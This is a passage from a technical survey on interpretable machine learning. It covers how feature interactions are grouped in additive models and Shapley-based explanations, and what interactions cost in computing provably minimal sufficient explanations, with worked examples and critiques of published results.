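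The ranking depends partly on the method. Neuropsychological tests came third here, but fifth and seventh in two rankings based on shuffling the data. Bosschieter and colleagues consider their ranking closer to the medical literature, which is fairly weak support for it. A model trained on only the top three groups was nearly as accurate as one with all nine. So a group can be important in a fitted model even if another model could be nearly as accurate without it.

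### Do people read the plots correctly?

Evidence on whether people understand interaction plots is limited and mixed. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested these models on doctors. They concluded that doctors can interpret the risk functions correctly and feel confident doing so, but that this depends on how complex the functions are.

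People did worse with heatmaps in a small study reported in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*. Twenty-five participants, from novices to experts, answered questions about how the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals. They were right 34% of the time with a main-effect curve and heatmaps, and 54% with separate curves for different conditions. When asked how long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, three people answered correctly with heatmaps and ten with curves. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert got 31% right with heatmaps, so experience did not seem to help.

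The comparison favors the method the researchers were proposing, but its design treated the formats unequally. Participants always saw the conditional curves first, after five practice questions on that format, and had no such practice with heatmaps. The scores are also based on only two questions per format.

Part of the difficulty may come from overlapping terms rather than from heatmaps. In the paper's pairwise comparison model, the hour has one curve and appears in seven surfaces, so a reader has to add up eight terms to find its effect. Disjoint groups would avoid this addition but would put the hour and its seven partners in one group of at least eight features. With ten levels per feature, that group's term would have at least 100 million cells.

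Tan and colleagues found that machine learning practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of non-additive ones, such as large decision trees, even though explanations that included interactions tended to be more accurate. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how several features jointly affect a prediction. The participants in its user study all had extensive machine learning experience, but they still found the display of interaction effects the hardest part.

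Even single curves differ in how much mental effort people think they take to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people about 144 plots and found that the number of peaks and valleys in a curve predicts this perceived effort. None of these results shows how accurately people can read a term with three or more features from its slices.

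## Grouping features to explain a model already trained

A bank or hospital may already rely on a model that it does not want to replace. It can leave the model unchanged and group features only in the explanation of the model's predictions.

### Value functions and Shapley values

Most such explanations start from a value function, which measures how the expected output changes when some features take the values they have in a particular record. For a record $x$ and a set of features $S$, one common version is

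$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\setminus S})] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where the features outside $S$ vary as they do in the data. With no features fixed, the value is zero. With all of them fixed, it is the prediction minus the average prediction.

Take the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, at the record $(1,1,1)$, with independent features that have mean 0:

| Fixed features | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1, x_3$ | $x_2, x_3$ | All |
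|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Fixing $x_2$ alone changes nothing, because $x_3$ still averages zero.

To compute Shapley values, one fixes the features one at a time, records how much each raises the value, and averages over all possible orders. Here $x_1$ always adds 1. Whichever of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is fixed first adds nothing and the other adds 2, so each averages 1. All three features therefore have a Shapley value of 1.

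Sivill and Flach consider this misleading because changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, while the same change in $x_1$ lowers it by 1. Their alternative assigns a value of 1 to $x_1$ and a joint value of 2 to the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$, without dividing it between the two features.

### Shapley Sets

The method Sivill and Flach propose, Shapley Sets, finds the groups with the recursive search described earlier, but applies it to the value function. Two sets $A$ and $B$ interact if

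$$|v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B)| > \varepsilon.$$

This is the four-point test if the missing features take their values from a single reference record instead of an average. The method forms the groups by repeating the test at randomly chosen records, then gives each group $G$ the value $v(G)$ for the prediction being explained.

These values equal the Shapley values when each group is treated as a single player. If the model is a sum of one term per group, fixing a group $G$ changes only its own term. Fixing $G$ therefore adds $v(G)$ regardless of which other groups are already fixed, so its average contribution over all orders is $v(G)$. With $k$ groups, this requires $k$ values of $v$ instead of $2^k$.

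The same reasoning lets us check a grouping by seeing whether each group's total is the same in every order. In the running example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together add 2 in every order, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ together add 1 in some orders and 3 in others. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a common approximation, which averages over random orders and their reverses, gives the exact total for every additive group after one pair of orders. It needs more orders only to divide the total within a group.

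Sivill and Flach tested their method, Shapley Sets, on three artificial functions of seven features and recovered every group. They report an average error of zero, compared with between 0.34 and 1.14 for ordinary Shapley values. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because they define the correct value of a feature as the joint value of its group. Under this definition, the correct value for each feature of $2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ is 2, so Shapley values of 1 and 1 count as errors even though they add up to the right total.

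A test on real data measured how far the prediction remained from its baseline after the feature or group with the largest attributed value was removed. In Boston housing data, the remaining distance was 0.007 or 0.020 for Shapley Sets, depending on the value function, and about 0.046 for two standard approximations of Shapley values. This test favors groups because removing one can remove several features, and a single group of all the features would get a perfect score of zero.

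A second test checked whether the values add up to the prediction. On diabetes data, Shapley Sets values were off by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.004 for one of the approximations. Missing an interaction produces this kind of gap. If the search separated $x_2$ from $x_3$ in the running example, the values would add up to 1 instead of 3. Sivill and Flach attribute the variable results on these data largely to the choice of $\varepsilon$.

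### iSHAP

Shapley Sets looks for groups that hold for the whole model. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, instead choose groups for each prediction. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition $\Pi$ of the features that minimizes

$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{S \in \Pi} v(S)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S \in \Pi} \frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2},$$

where $f$ is shifted so that its average is zero. The first part is the squared error from adding up the groups' separate values. The second counts the pairs of features that share a group, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each pair. In the running example, the prediction is 3:

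| Partition | Sum of values | Squared error | Pairs | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}, \{x_2\}, \{x_3\}$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4$ |
| $\{x_1\}, \{x_2, x_3\}$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | $3\lambda$ |

The correct partition scores best for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 4. This range depends on the units of the output. If the output were in cents instead of dollars, the squared error would be 10,000 times as large, so $\lambda$ would have to be multiplied by the same factor to give the same groups.

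Once iSHAP has chosen the groups, it computes Shapley values with the groups as players. The explanation therefore always adds up to the prediction, even if the groups still interact.

The objective depends on only one total, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. For $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, again with independent zero-mean features, the prediction and each feature's separate value are all zero. Leaving the four features ungrouped therefore gives an objective of zero, and iSHAP reports no groups even though both interactions are strong.

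### The pairwise test and the search

iSHAP first tests all pairs of features for interactions so that it doesn't have to score every partition. It generates many artificial records, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being fixed at its value in the record of interest, and runs the model on them. For each pair, it sorts these same outputs into four sets, according to whether neither feature, only the first, only the second or both are fixed. A t-test on the four averages then checks whether fixing one feature changes the average output by the same amount whether or not the other is fixed.

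This tests the average interaction over all contexts, meaning all choices of which other features to fix. An average can be zero even when the interaction is strong in every context. Consider $x_1x_2 - 2x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with independent zero-mean features:

| Pair | Interaction with the third feature free | Interaction with the third feature fixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
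| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The test finds no edge between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and more samples would not change this because the true average is zero. But both features have an edge to $x_3$, so all three are still in one connected component.

Such a path does not always exist. For $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$ at the same record, the value is 1 if at least two features are fixed and 0 otherwise. Each pair's interaction is 1 with the third feature free and −1 with it fixed, so all three average interactions are zero. The test finds no edges, and iSHAP reports three separate features with a value of 1/3 each. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly rule out a pair when its average interaction is zero and no path connects its two features.

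After the tests, the exact version of iSHAP scores every partition whose groups are connected in the interaction graph. The greedy version starts with single features and repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the objective most, until no merge lowers it. In the example in the table, the prediction is −1 and single features have an objective of 1. Putting all three features in one group gives an objective of $3\lambda$, so the exact search chooses that group if $\lambda$ is below 1/3. The greedy search stops at single features, because merging $x_3$ with either of the others adds $\lambda$ and leaves the squared error at 1.

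### Accuracy on artificial and real data

Xu and colleagues generated random group-additive functions of 4 to 100 features. Each function was a sum of products or a sum of sines of weighted sums. They measured how well iSHAP recovered the groups and compared it with nSHAP, which gives a separate value to every subset of features. iSHAP recovered whole groups more accurately than nSHAP on functions of up to ten features, the range in which nSHAP finished within ten minutes per explanation. iSHAP's accuracy on whole groups fell as the number of features grew, though it still found many of the correct pairs.

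The pairwise test improved the recovery score by 47% for the greedy search and 20% for the exact one, compared with searches that allowed any merger. It also cut the exact search's running time by 95%. The greedy search was almost as accurate as the exact one, but these functions may have been easy for it because the features were independent and their means were mostly well above zero. With such means, two features in a product usually show an interaction even when the others are free to vary.

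To test explanations on real data, Xu and colleagues took two records and built a third by choosing each feature's value from one or the other at random. They predicted the model's output for the new record by adding up the matching parts of the two explanations. On the Credit data, iSHAP's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9, so they explained 90% of the variance in the model's outputs. SHAP (the standard method based on single-feature Shapley values), nSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one record) reached 0.6 to 0.7.

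Larger groups make this test easier. An explanation with groups applies only if the new record takes all the features in each group from the same original record, so Xu and colleagues drew new records until they met this condition. If all the features were in one group, the new record would be a copy of an original and the prediction would be perfect. The penalty on pairs keeps iSHAP from putting all the features in one group, but part of its lead may come from this condition.

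Their main example is a prediction of high bicycle demand on a winter Saturday. SHAP treats winter and humidity as raising demand and the moderate temperature as lowering it, which makes little sense to a reader. nSHAP gives nonzero values to 751 of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. For example, temperature alone gets −702, and season and temperature together get 259. iSHAP reports two groups with more than one feature. One contains season, humidity and temperature, because the day was dry and fairly warm for winter. The other contains the day of the week and the wind speed, because it was a Saturday with little wind.

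Xu and colleagues also report a user study in which people found iSHAP's explanations more interpretable and trustworthy. These are readers' impressions, and an explanation with only two interactions could seem clearer partly because it leaves out real ones.

### Groups chosen in advance

Sometimes the user already knows which groups to report. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compute Shapley values for groups of features that the user chooses by subject matter or correlation. They do not test whether the model is additive across these groups.

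One example uses a random forest trained on data from 10,302 car insurance customers to predict who would make a claim. Sorting the 23 features into personal information, track record and car information leaves eight combinations of groups to evaluate instead of more than eight million combinations of features. For a 37-year-old father with ten motor vehicle points and a recently revoked license, the track record raised the predicted risk considerably. The explanation does not show which part of his record mattered most, or whether it mattered more because of his age. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) extends the idea to time series, where each group is a set of variables during one stretch of time.

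A group's value can be computed by treating the group as a single player or, more simply, by adding up its members' Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group's features, and features in different groups are independent. Otherwise they can differ. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with independent zero-mean features, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values for the pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ sum to 2/3. If the pair is treated as a single player, its value is 1/2, because the output is split equally between the pair and $x_3$.

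When features are independent, both methods split an interaction of only two features in different groups equally between those groups, so it cannot make their results differ. In simulations, Jullum and colleagues found almost no difference for products of two features, but a large one for nonlinear two-feature interactions, even with independent features. The large difference may come from error in their simulated averages, since the equal split holds for any two-feature interaction.

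Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue against adding up single-feature values because the sum can depend on how one records the features. Suppose the log-odds of default are $-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ count short and long payment delays. For a borrower with $x = (0, 40, 20)$ and a baseline of zeros, either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone raises the predicted probability from almost 0 to almost 1. Each of these two features gets a value of 1/2, so payment delays get 1/2 in total.

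If we replace $x_1$ with the total number of delays, which is also 40, the log-odds become $-10$ plus the total, plus $x_2$, plus $x_3$, and any of the three is enough on its own. Each gets 1/3, so payment delays now get 2/3, although the borrower and the prediction are the same. If the two counts form a single player, they get 1/2 in both cases.

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) judge whether a proposed group acts as a unit. They split a prediction into interactions and measure the share of the members' total effect that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In the running example, this share is 100% for $\{x_2,x_3\}$ and zero for $\{x_1,x_2\}$. In a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, and "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in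 half, scored 0.43.

However, this measure does not test separability. For example, in $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ with zero-mean features, no interaction contains all three features, so the full group scores zero, but a group-additive model still has to put all three in one group.

### One prediction versus the whole model

Groups found for a single prediction may not hold for others. In the running example with independent features, the interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$ at a given record is the functional ANOVA component $2(x_2-\mu_2)(x_3-\mu_3)$, which is zero if either feature is at its mean. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are standard normal, iSHAP with $\lambda = 0.005$, the value Xu and colleagues use in their artificial tests, would separate them in about 10% of records, even with exact values. The simpler explanation is accurate for those records, but a group-additive model built from it would lose an interaction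 that accounts for four fifths of the variance.

Explaining the prediction for a record far from the average can require a group of features. Xu and colleagues explain why a model predicted that a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP attributes a 7.1-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of survival to hypertension, though it is a known risk factor. iSHAP groups hypertension with age and diabetes. Xu and colleagues suggest that both conditions matter less at 55 than among the mostly older patients in the data. The same model might need no such group for a patient of typical age.

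If the whole model separates along some groups, the value function defined above also separates along them at every record, so explaining a single prediction can split these groups further but cannot join features from different ones. One could therefore explain many records, combine all the edges and take the connected components as the groups. Each additional record may reveal a missed interaction, but it may also add a false edge.

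*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) also combines many explanations in one graph and looks for modules of features in it. But its graph uses the features' separate contributions, which can rise and fall together just because the features are correlated.

Groups that differ between records also make the records harder to compare. If one patient's explanation has a value for age, hypertension and diabetes together and another's has a value for age alone, a reader can't tell from those values how differently the model treated the two patients' ages. But for language models, it may only make sense to group words separately for each prediction, because a word's role depends on its sentence. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the sentence "The acting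 was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the predicted sentiment on its own and raises it in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

### When the value function groups correlated features

The value function above lets the missing features vary independently of the fixed ones. It therefore evaluates the model on some unrealistic records, as the query tests do. A conditional value function avoids this by averaging only over records that are plausible given the fixed features:

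$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Fixing one feature now also changes the expected values of the features correlated with it, so even a linear model appears to contain interactions, as Fumagalli and colleagues show. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and both features are standard normal with correlation 0.5. At $(1,1)$, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, so $x_1$ alone has a value of 1.5, and so does $x_2$. These values sum to 3, but both features together have a value of 2. Because of this difference of 1, iSHAP would group the features for any $\lambda$ below 1, even though the function is additive.

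Correlation can also hide a real interaction. Take $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ at the same record. Under the conditional value function, each feature alone still has a value of 1.5 and both together have a value of 3, so the measured interaction is 0. Under the first value function, each feature alone has a value of 0 and both together have a value of 3, so the measured interaction is 3.

Sivill and Flach see grouping correlated features as an advantage. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + x_3$, the data also contain $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_3$, and all three features equal 1 or −1 equally often. At $(1,1,1)$, the conditional Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 1/2 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Leaving $x_2$, which the model does not use, out of the explanation would double the value of $x_3$ without any change to the model. Grouping $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives them a joint value of 1, the same value $x_3$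 would get if $x_2$ were left out.

They tested this with boosted trees trained on a linear function of five features, two of which were proportional to each other. Adding an unused copy of one of these two roughly doubled the error of the conditional Shapley values, from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074. But the groups depended heavily on $\varepsilon$, because it is hard to say how much correlation should join two features.

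Sivill and Flach suggest running the method with both value functions to find out where a group comes from. If $x_1$ is a multiple of $x_2$ in the running example, the first value function gives the groups $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$, while the conditional one puts all three features together. The extra link between $x_1$ and the others comes from the data, so it doesn't justify a joint term for all three features in a group-additive model.

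## Group size and the cost of guaranteed explanations

Shapley values are averages over many inputs, so they do not guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if some of the features changed. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, however the other features change. The full set of features is always sufficient, so small sets are more informative. A minimum explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest possible features, and interactions measurably increase the work needed to find one.

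Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when $x_1 + 2x_2x_3 - 0.5$ is at least zero, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1. At $(1,1,1)$ the score is 2.5. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 keeps the score at 0.5 or more, so $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient to guarantee a "yes". It is also a minimum explanation, because the score can fall to −0.5 if no feature is fixed.

The pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is also sufficient, and freeing either feature would break the guarantee. A greedy search starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time as long as the guarantee holds. If it frees $x_1$ first, it ends with this pair. Greedy searches therefore find explanations that cannot be reduced further, but not always the smallest ones.

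For neural networks, a program called a verifier has to prove the guarantee. In each query, the verifier checks whether any input in a given region changes the prediction. Even a single query can take exponential time in the worst case, so the number of queries matters a great deal.

### Ranking the features of an additive model

In an additive model, each free feature can lower the score by up to a fixed amount, regardless of the other features' values. Suppose the score is 3 and five features can lower it by 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Freeing the first three lowers the score by at most 2.5, but freeing a fourth could lower it by more than 3, so the minimum explanation contains the other two. A greedy search that first frees the feature worth 2 and then one worth 1 can't free any more, which leaves three features in its explanation.

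Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) turn this ranking into an algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. For each curve, a verifier repeatedly halves an interval containing the lowest value within the allowed region, until the features can be ranked. A binary search then finds how many of the top features to fix. The number of queries is at most linear in the size of the model.

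On breast cancer data with 30 features, the method's explanations contained 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds, while two greedy searches returned about 16 features after more than ten minutes. On HELOC, a data set about home equity credit lines, the method returned 5.6 features, compared with 15.6 and 9.5 for the greedy searches, but was slower than both. When 1,000 sampled points per curve replaced the verifier, the method took seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 25% of the resulting explanations on HELOC and 31% on another credit data set.

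Computing time also depends on the type of curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that finding a minimum explanation takes polynomial time when each feature has a few possible values, because an algorithm can try them all. The same holds for splines, because their lowest points can be calculated. When features are continuous and the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, finding the lowest point of even one curve can be hard. Sorting features into bins before training avoids this problem.

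Additivity helps less with Shapley values. Computing them exactly for the predicted class is intractable in general, even for an additive model whose features each take only a few values. The cutoff between the classes makes the features interact in determining the predicted class, although they do not interact in the score.

### Why a few interactions make the problem hard

Ranking fails in the running example because how far freeing a feature can lower the score depends on which others are already free. Freeing $x_1$ alone can lower the score by 1, and freeing $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone can lower it by 2. A ranking would free $x_1$ first and then stop, because a further drop of 2 would bring the total to 3, above the available 2.5. But freeing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together can also lower the score by only 2, since their product is already zero when one of them is.

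Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that finding a minimum explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard even if each term contains at most some constant number of features. Solving a problem in the more familiar class NP means deciding whether there is a solution that can be checked quickly, such as a timetable without clashes. For a problem in $\Sigma_2^P$, one must decide whether there is a choice that works against every possible response. Here the choice is a small set of features to fix, and the responses are all the values the other features could take.

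Checking one proposed set is already hard, and the number of sets grows exponentially. Under standard assumptions, even if each verification query were answered instantly, finding an explanation would take exponentially many queries in the worst case. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already found the same difficulty for ordinary multilayer networks, but a polynomial-time solution for linear models. By this measure, models with small interactions can be as hard to explain as models with unrestricted ones. However, Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the amount of computation required is the right definition of interpretability.

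These differences would disappear if P equaled NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

The hardness proof has an error. It uses logical formulas in which each condition contains at most $d$ variables, but it requires one condition to contain every variable. Such a formula has at most $d$ variables in total, so brute force solves it easily. The theorem is still true, and a direct argument proves it for terms of at most three features.

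A standard hard problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ is to decide whether some yes/no variables $u_i$ can be set so that a formula holds for every setting of the remaining variables. The formula holds if at least one of its conditions does, and each condition involves at most three variables. Two features, $a_i$ and $b_i$, replace each $u_i$, and both equal 1 in the record to be explained. Conditions that required $u_i$ to be true now require $a_i = 1$, and those that required it to be false now require $b_i = 1$. The record's other values are chosen so that at least one condition holds.

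Each condition becomes a term that adds 1 when it holds, and a constant of −0.5 makes the score negative when none does. A large penalty applies whenever $a_i$ and $b_i$ are both 0, so a sufficient explanation must fix at least one of them. If the explanation may contain only one feature per pair, it must set every $u_i$ to "true" or "false" and leave everything else free. Such an explanation exists exactly when the original problem has a solution.

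### Merging terms into groups

Refaeli and colleagues merge terms that share features into disjoint groups, which are again the connected components of a graph. This brings the number of solver calls back to linear without changing any predictions.

For every set of free features within a group, the algorithm needs the largest amount by which the group's term can lower the score:

| Free features | Largest loss |
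|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 |

Because the groups share no features, their worst cases can occur together. An explanation is therefore sufficient exactly when the groups' losses total at most 2.5. An optimizer frees as many features as it can within this limit, here $x_2$ and $x_3$, and returns $\{x_1\}$.

A verifier first computes a lower and an upper bound for each loss. The optimizer then solves the problem once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds. If both solutions have the same size, the one from the upper bounds is a minimum explanation. Otherwise, the verifier halves each uncertain interval and the optimizer solves both versions again. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model, and Refaeli and colleagues count each round as three solver calls, one for a batch of verification queries and two for the optimizations.

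The batch of queries grows exponentially with group size, because a group of $s$ features has $2^s - 1$ nonempty sets of free features. Each query also becomes harder. The obvious exact method checks every region where a ReLU network is linear, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that essentially no method does better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture.

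The last column of the table gives the largest possible number of such regions for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

| Features in the group | Sets of free features | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 3 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 15 | 679,121 |
| 6 | 63 | 83 million |
| 8 | 255 | 5.1 billion |

Practical verifiers can often rule out many regions at once, but the guarantee of a linear number of calls is useful only if the largest group is small.

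The same losses give the smallest set of features that could flip the prediction. In the running example, freeing $x_1$ and $x_2$ can lower the score by 3, more than the available 2.5, while freeing any single feature is not enough.

### Strong sufficiency

If a model has a term for every pair of features, all the features merge into one group. For HELOC, which has 22 features, that group has almost 4.2 million sets of free features. Refaeli and colleagues avoid merging in such models by using a stricter guarantee, strong sufficiency, which must hold even when a shared feature takes different values in different terms.

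Their example has three yes/no features and two terms, $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$ and $f_{23}(x_2,x_3)$. In the record $(1,0,1)$, suppose an explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$ and leaves $x_2$ free:

| Value of $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive for both values, so the explanation is sufficient. Under strong sufficiency, the first term may use $x_2 = 0$ while the second uses $x_2 = 1$. The score is then −4, so the explanation is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, because strong sufficiency also covers real inputs, where all terms use the same value for each feature.

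Each term now needs its own short list of losses. With 22 single-feature terms and 231 pairs, the HELOC model needs 715 losses instead of 4.2 million. However, the smallest strongly sufficient explanation may contain more features than necessary, because it must also hold for combinations that no input can have.

On two data sets with eight features, an exhaustive search could find the true minimum number of fixed features. This minimum averaged 0.62 for diabetes and 1.26 for Californian housing, compared with 0.82 and 1.57 under strong sufficiency. The averages can be below one because some records need no fixed features. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the exhaustive search solved none of the 200 test records.

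For one patient in a heart disease dataset, the method fixed five features, including the type of chest pain and angina during exercise, to guarantee a prediction of no disease, while a greedy search needed eight. Refaeli and colleagues say that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method rules out only strongly sufficient explanations, so a smaller ordinary one could still exist.

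### Results on nine data sets

For each of nine data sets, Refaeli and colleagues trained one model with all pairs and one sparse model with small merged groups. They allowed continuous features to vary by up to 0.1 standard deviations. For the sparse models, the table compares the average size of the minimum explanations with that of the explanations found by two greedy searches, as a percentage of all features. One search frees features in a fixed order, and the other starts with those that affect the score least. All three methods use the same verifier.

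| Data set (features) | Minimum | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity | Accuracy, sparse | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (14) | 19.5% | 25.7% | 23.7% | 0.8647 | 0.8635 |
| Bicycle rentals (12) | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.9163 | 0.9232 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Californian housing (8) | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 0.8777 | 0.8886 |
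| COMPAS (13) | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% | 0.6799 | 0.6742 |
| Diabetes (8) | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.7% | 0.7273 | 0.7273 |
| German credit (20) | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% | 0.7250 | 0.7250 |
| Heart disease (13) | 18.9% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 0.8525 | 0.8525 |
| HELOC (22) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% | 0.7405 | 0.7245 |

A minimum explanation is never larger than a greedy one for the same record, so only the size of the gap is informative. On HELOC, minimum explanations averaged about 4.6 features, compared with about 12.1 and 13.7 for the two greedy searches. On Californian housing, the greedy search by sensitivity found explanations almost as small as the minimum in 10 seconds per record, compared with 50 for the minimum search.

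Some of the large gaps may come from unfinished searches. On HELOC, the greedy searches averaged 50 minutes or more per record, close to the one-hour limit that Refaeli and colleagues report for other runs. Finding the minimum explanations took about 12 minutes.

In the all-pairs models, strongly sufficient explanations were smaller on average than both greedy results on only four of the nine data sets. On COMPAS, they contained 50.6% of the features, compared with 39.9% for the explanations found by the search by sensitivity. But strongly sufficient explanations were much faster to find on most data sets.

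Restricting the interactions did little clear harm to accuracy on these data sets. Sparse models were more accurate on three, less accurate on two and equally accurate on four. The largest loss, on Californian housing, was 0.011, or about two standard errors of a single accuracy. On HELOC, the sparse model was more accurate by 0.016, or about 1.6 standard errors. The four ties were on test sets of only 61 to 200 records, where a small difference could easily go undetected.

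The size of every explanation depends on how much the features outside it are allowed to vary. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features in the heart disease data take any value in their observed range, strongly sufficient explanations grew from 29% to 61% of the features. The guarantee also covers unrealistic combinations of correlated features, which can make explanations larger than they would need to be for real records.

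### Higher-order interactions

Refaeli and colleagues used the bicycle data to measure how the cost grows with interaction order. They raised the limit on group size along with the order:

| Interaction order | Group size limit | Accuracy | Average features fixed | Average time per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9163 | 2.82 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9180 | 2.90 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9295 | 3.37 | 58 minutes |

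At orders 2 and 3, the method solved nearly every record. At order 4, it returned a usable explanation within an hour per record for only 1,096 of 3,450 records (31.8%). The averages in the last row cover only these records, which were probably the easier ones. Accuracy barely improved from order 2 to order 3. It rose by more than one percentage point at order 4, but most predictions were left without an explanation.

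Purely additive models took far less time to explain. On the bicycle data, a minimum explanation of one took less than two seconds on average. On the heart disease data, it took one second for the additive model and about three minutes for the sparse model with pairs, although the two were equally accurate. Pairs were more useful on Californian housing, where they raised accuracy from 0.862 to 0.878 in the sparse model but increased explanation time from 6 seconds to 50.

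### How often are the groups small?

Refaeli and colleagues chose the group limits themselves in these experiments. To test whether small groups also arise from data, they trained ordinary neural networks on the diabetes and heart disease data, detected the most important interactions, and built additive models that included only those interactions. The largest groups had three or four features, while the datasets had eight and 13. The method then found a minimum explanation for every test record, in about a minute on average.

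Accuracy fell from 0.753 to 0.727 on the diabetes data and from 0.869 to 0.836 on the heart disease data. The test sets are small, so these drops amount to four more errors on the diabetes data and two more on the heart disease data.

Two small data sets are limited evidence that sparsity is common. The detection procedure also keeps only the strongest interactions, which favors small groups. Including a few weak or falsely detected interactions could merge these into larger groups, and some systems have large groups even without such errors. The simulated robot arm, for example, has a group of six joint angles, and most of the bicycle explanations ran out of time when the group size limit was six.

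## Alternatives to large disjoint groups

A single feature can join most of the others into one group, as $x_3$ does in $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$. Such a group is correct but may be too large to plot. A modeler can instead let small terms share features, multiply curves rather than add them, or divide the data into regions where the interactions are weak.

### Pairwise terms that share features

A GA²M keeps one curve per feature and adds a surface for each pair in a chosen set $P$:

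$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

The pairs can overlap, so $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ needs two surfaces and no function of three features.

Lou and colleagues choose pairs greedily. They fit the curves, then repeatedly add the pair that best explains the remaining error. Fitting a surface for every candidate would take too long, so their ranking method, FAST, cuts each of the two features once and predicts a constant in each of the four quadrants. In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features, the curves leave $2x_2x_3$ unexplained. Cuts at zero in $x_2$ and $x_3$ account for 41% of its variance, while cuts in any other pair explain none of it.

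In 2013 Lou and colleagues reported that GA²Ms predicted almost as well as the best unrestricted models on several data sets, but a gap remains on some data. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, tested the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GA²M, on Californian house prices. Its RMSE was about $48,900, compared with $45,000 for unrestricted boosted trees.

### Collecting one feature's effect

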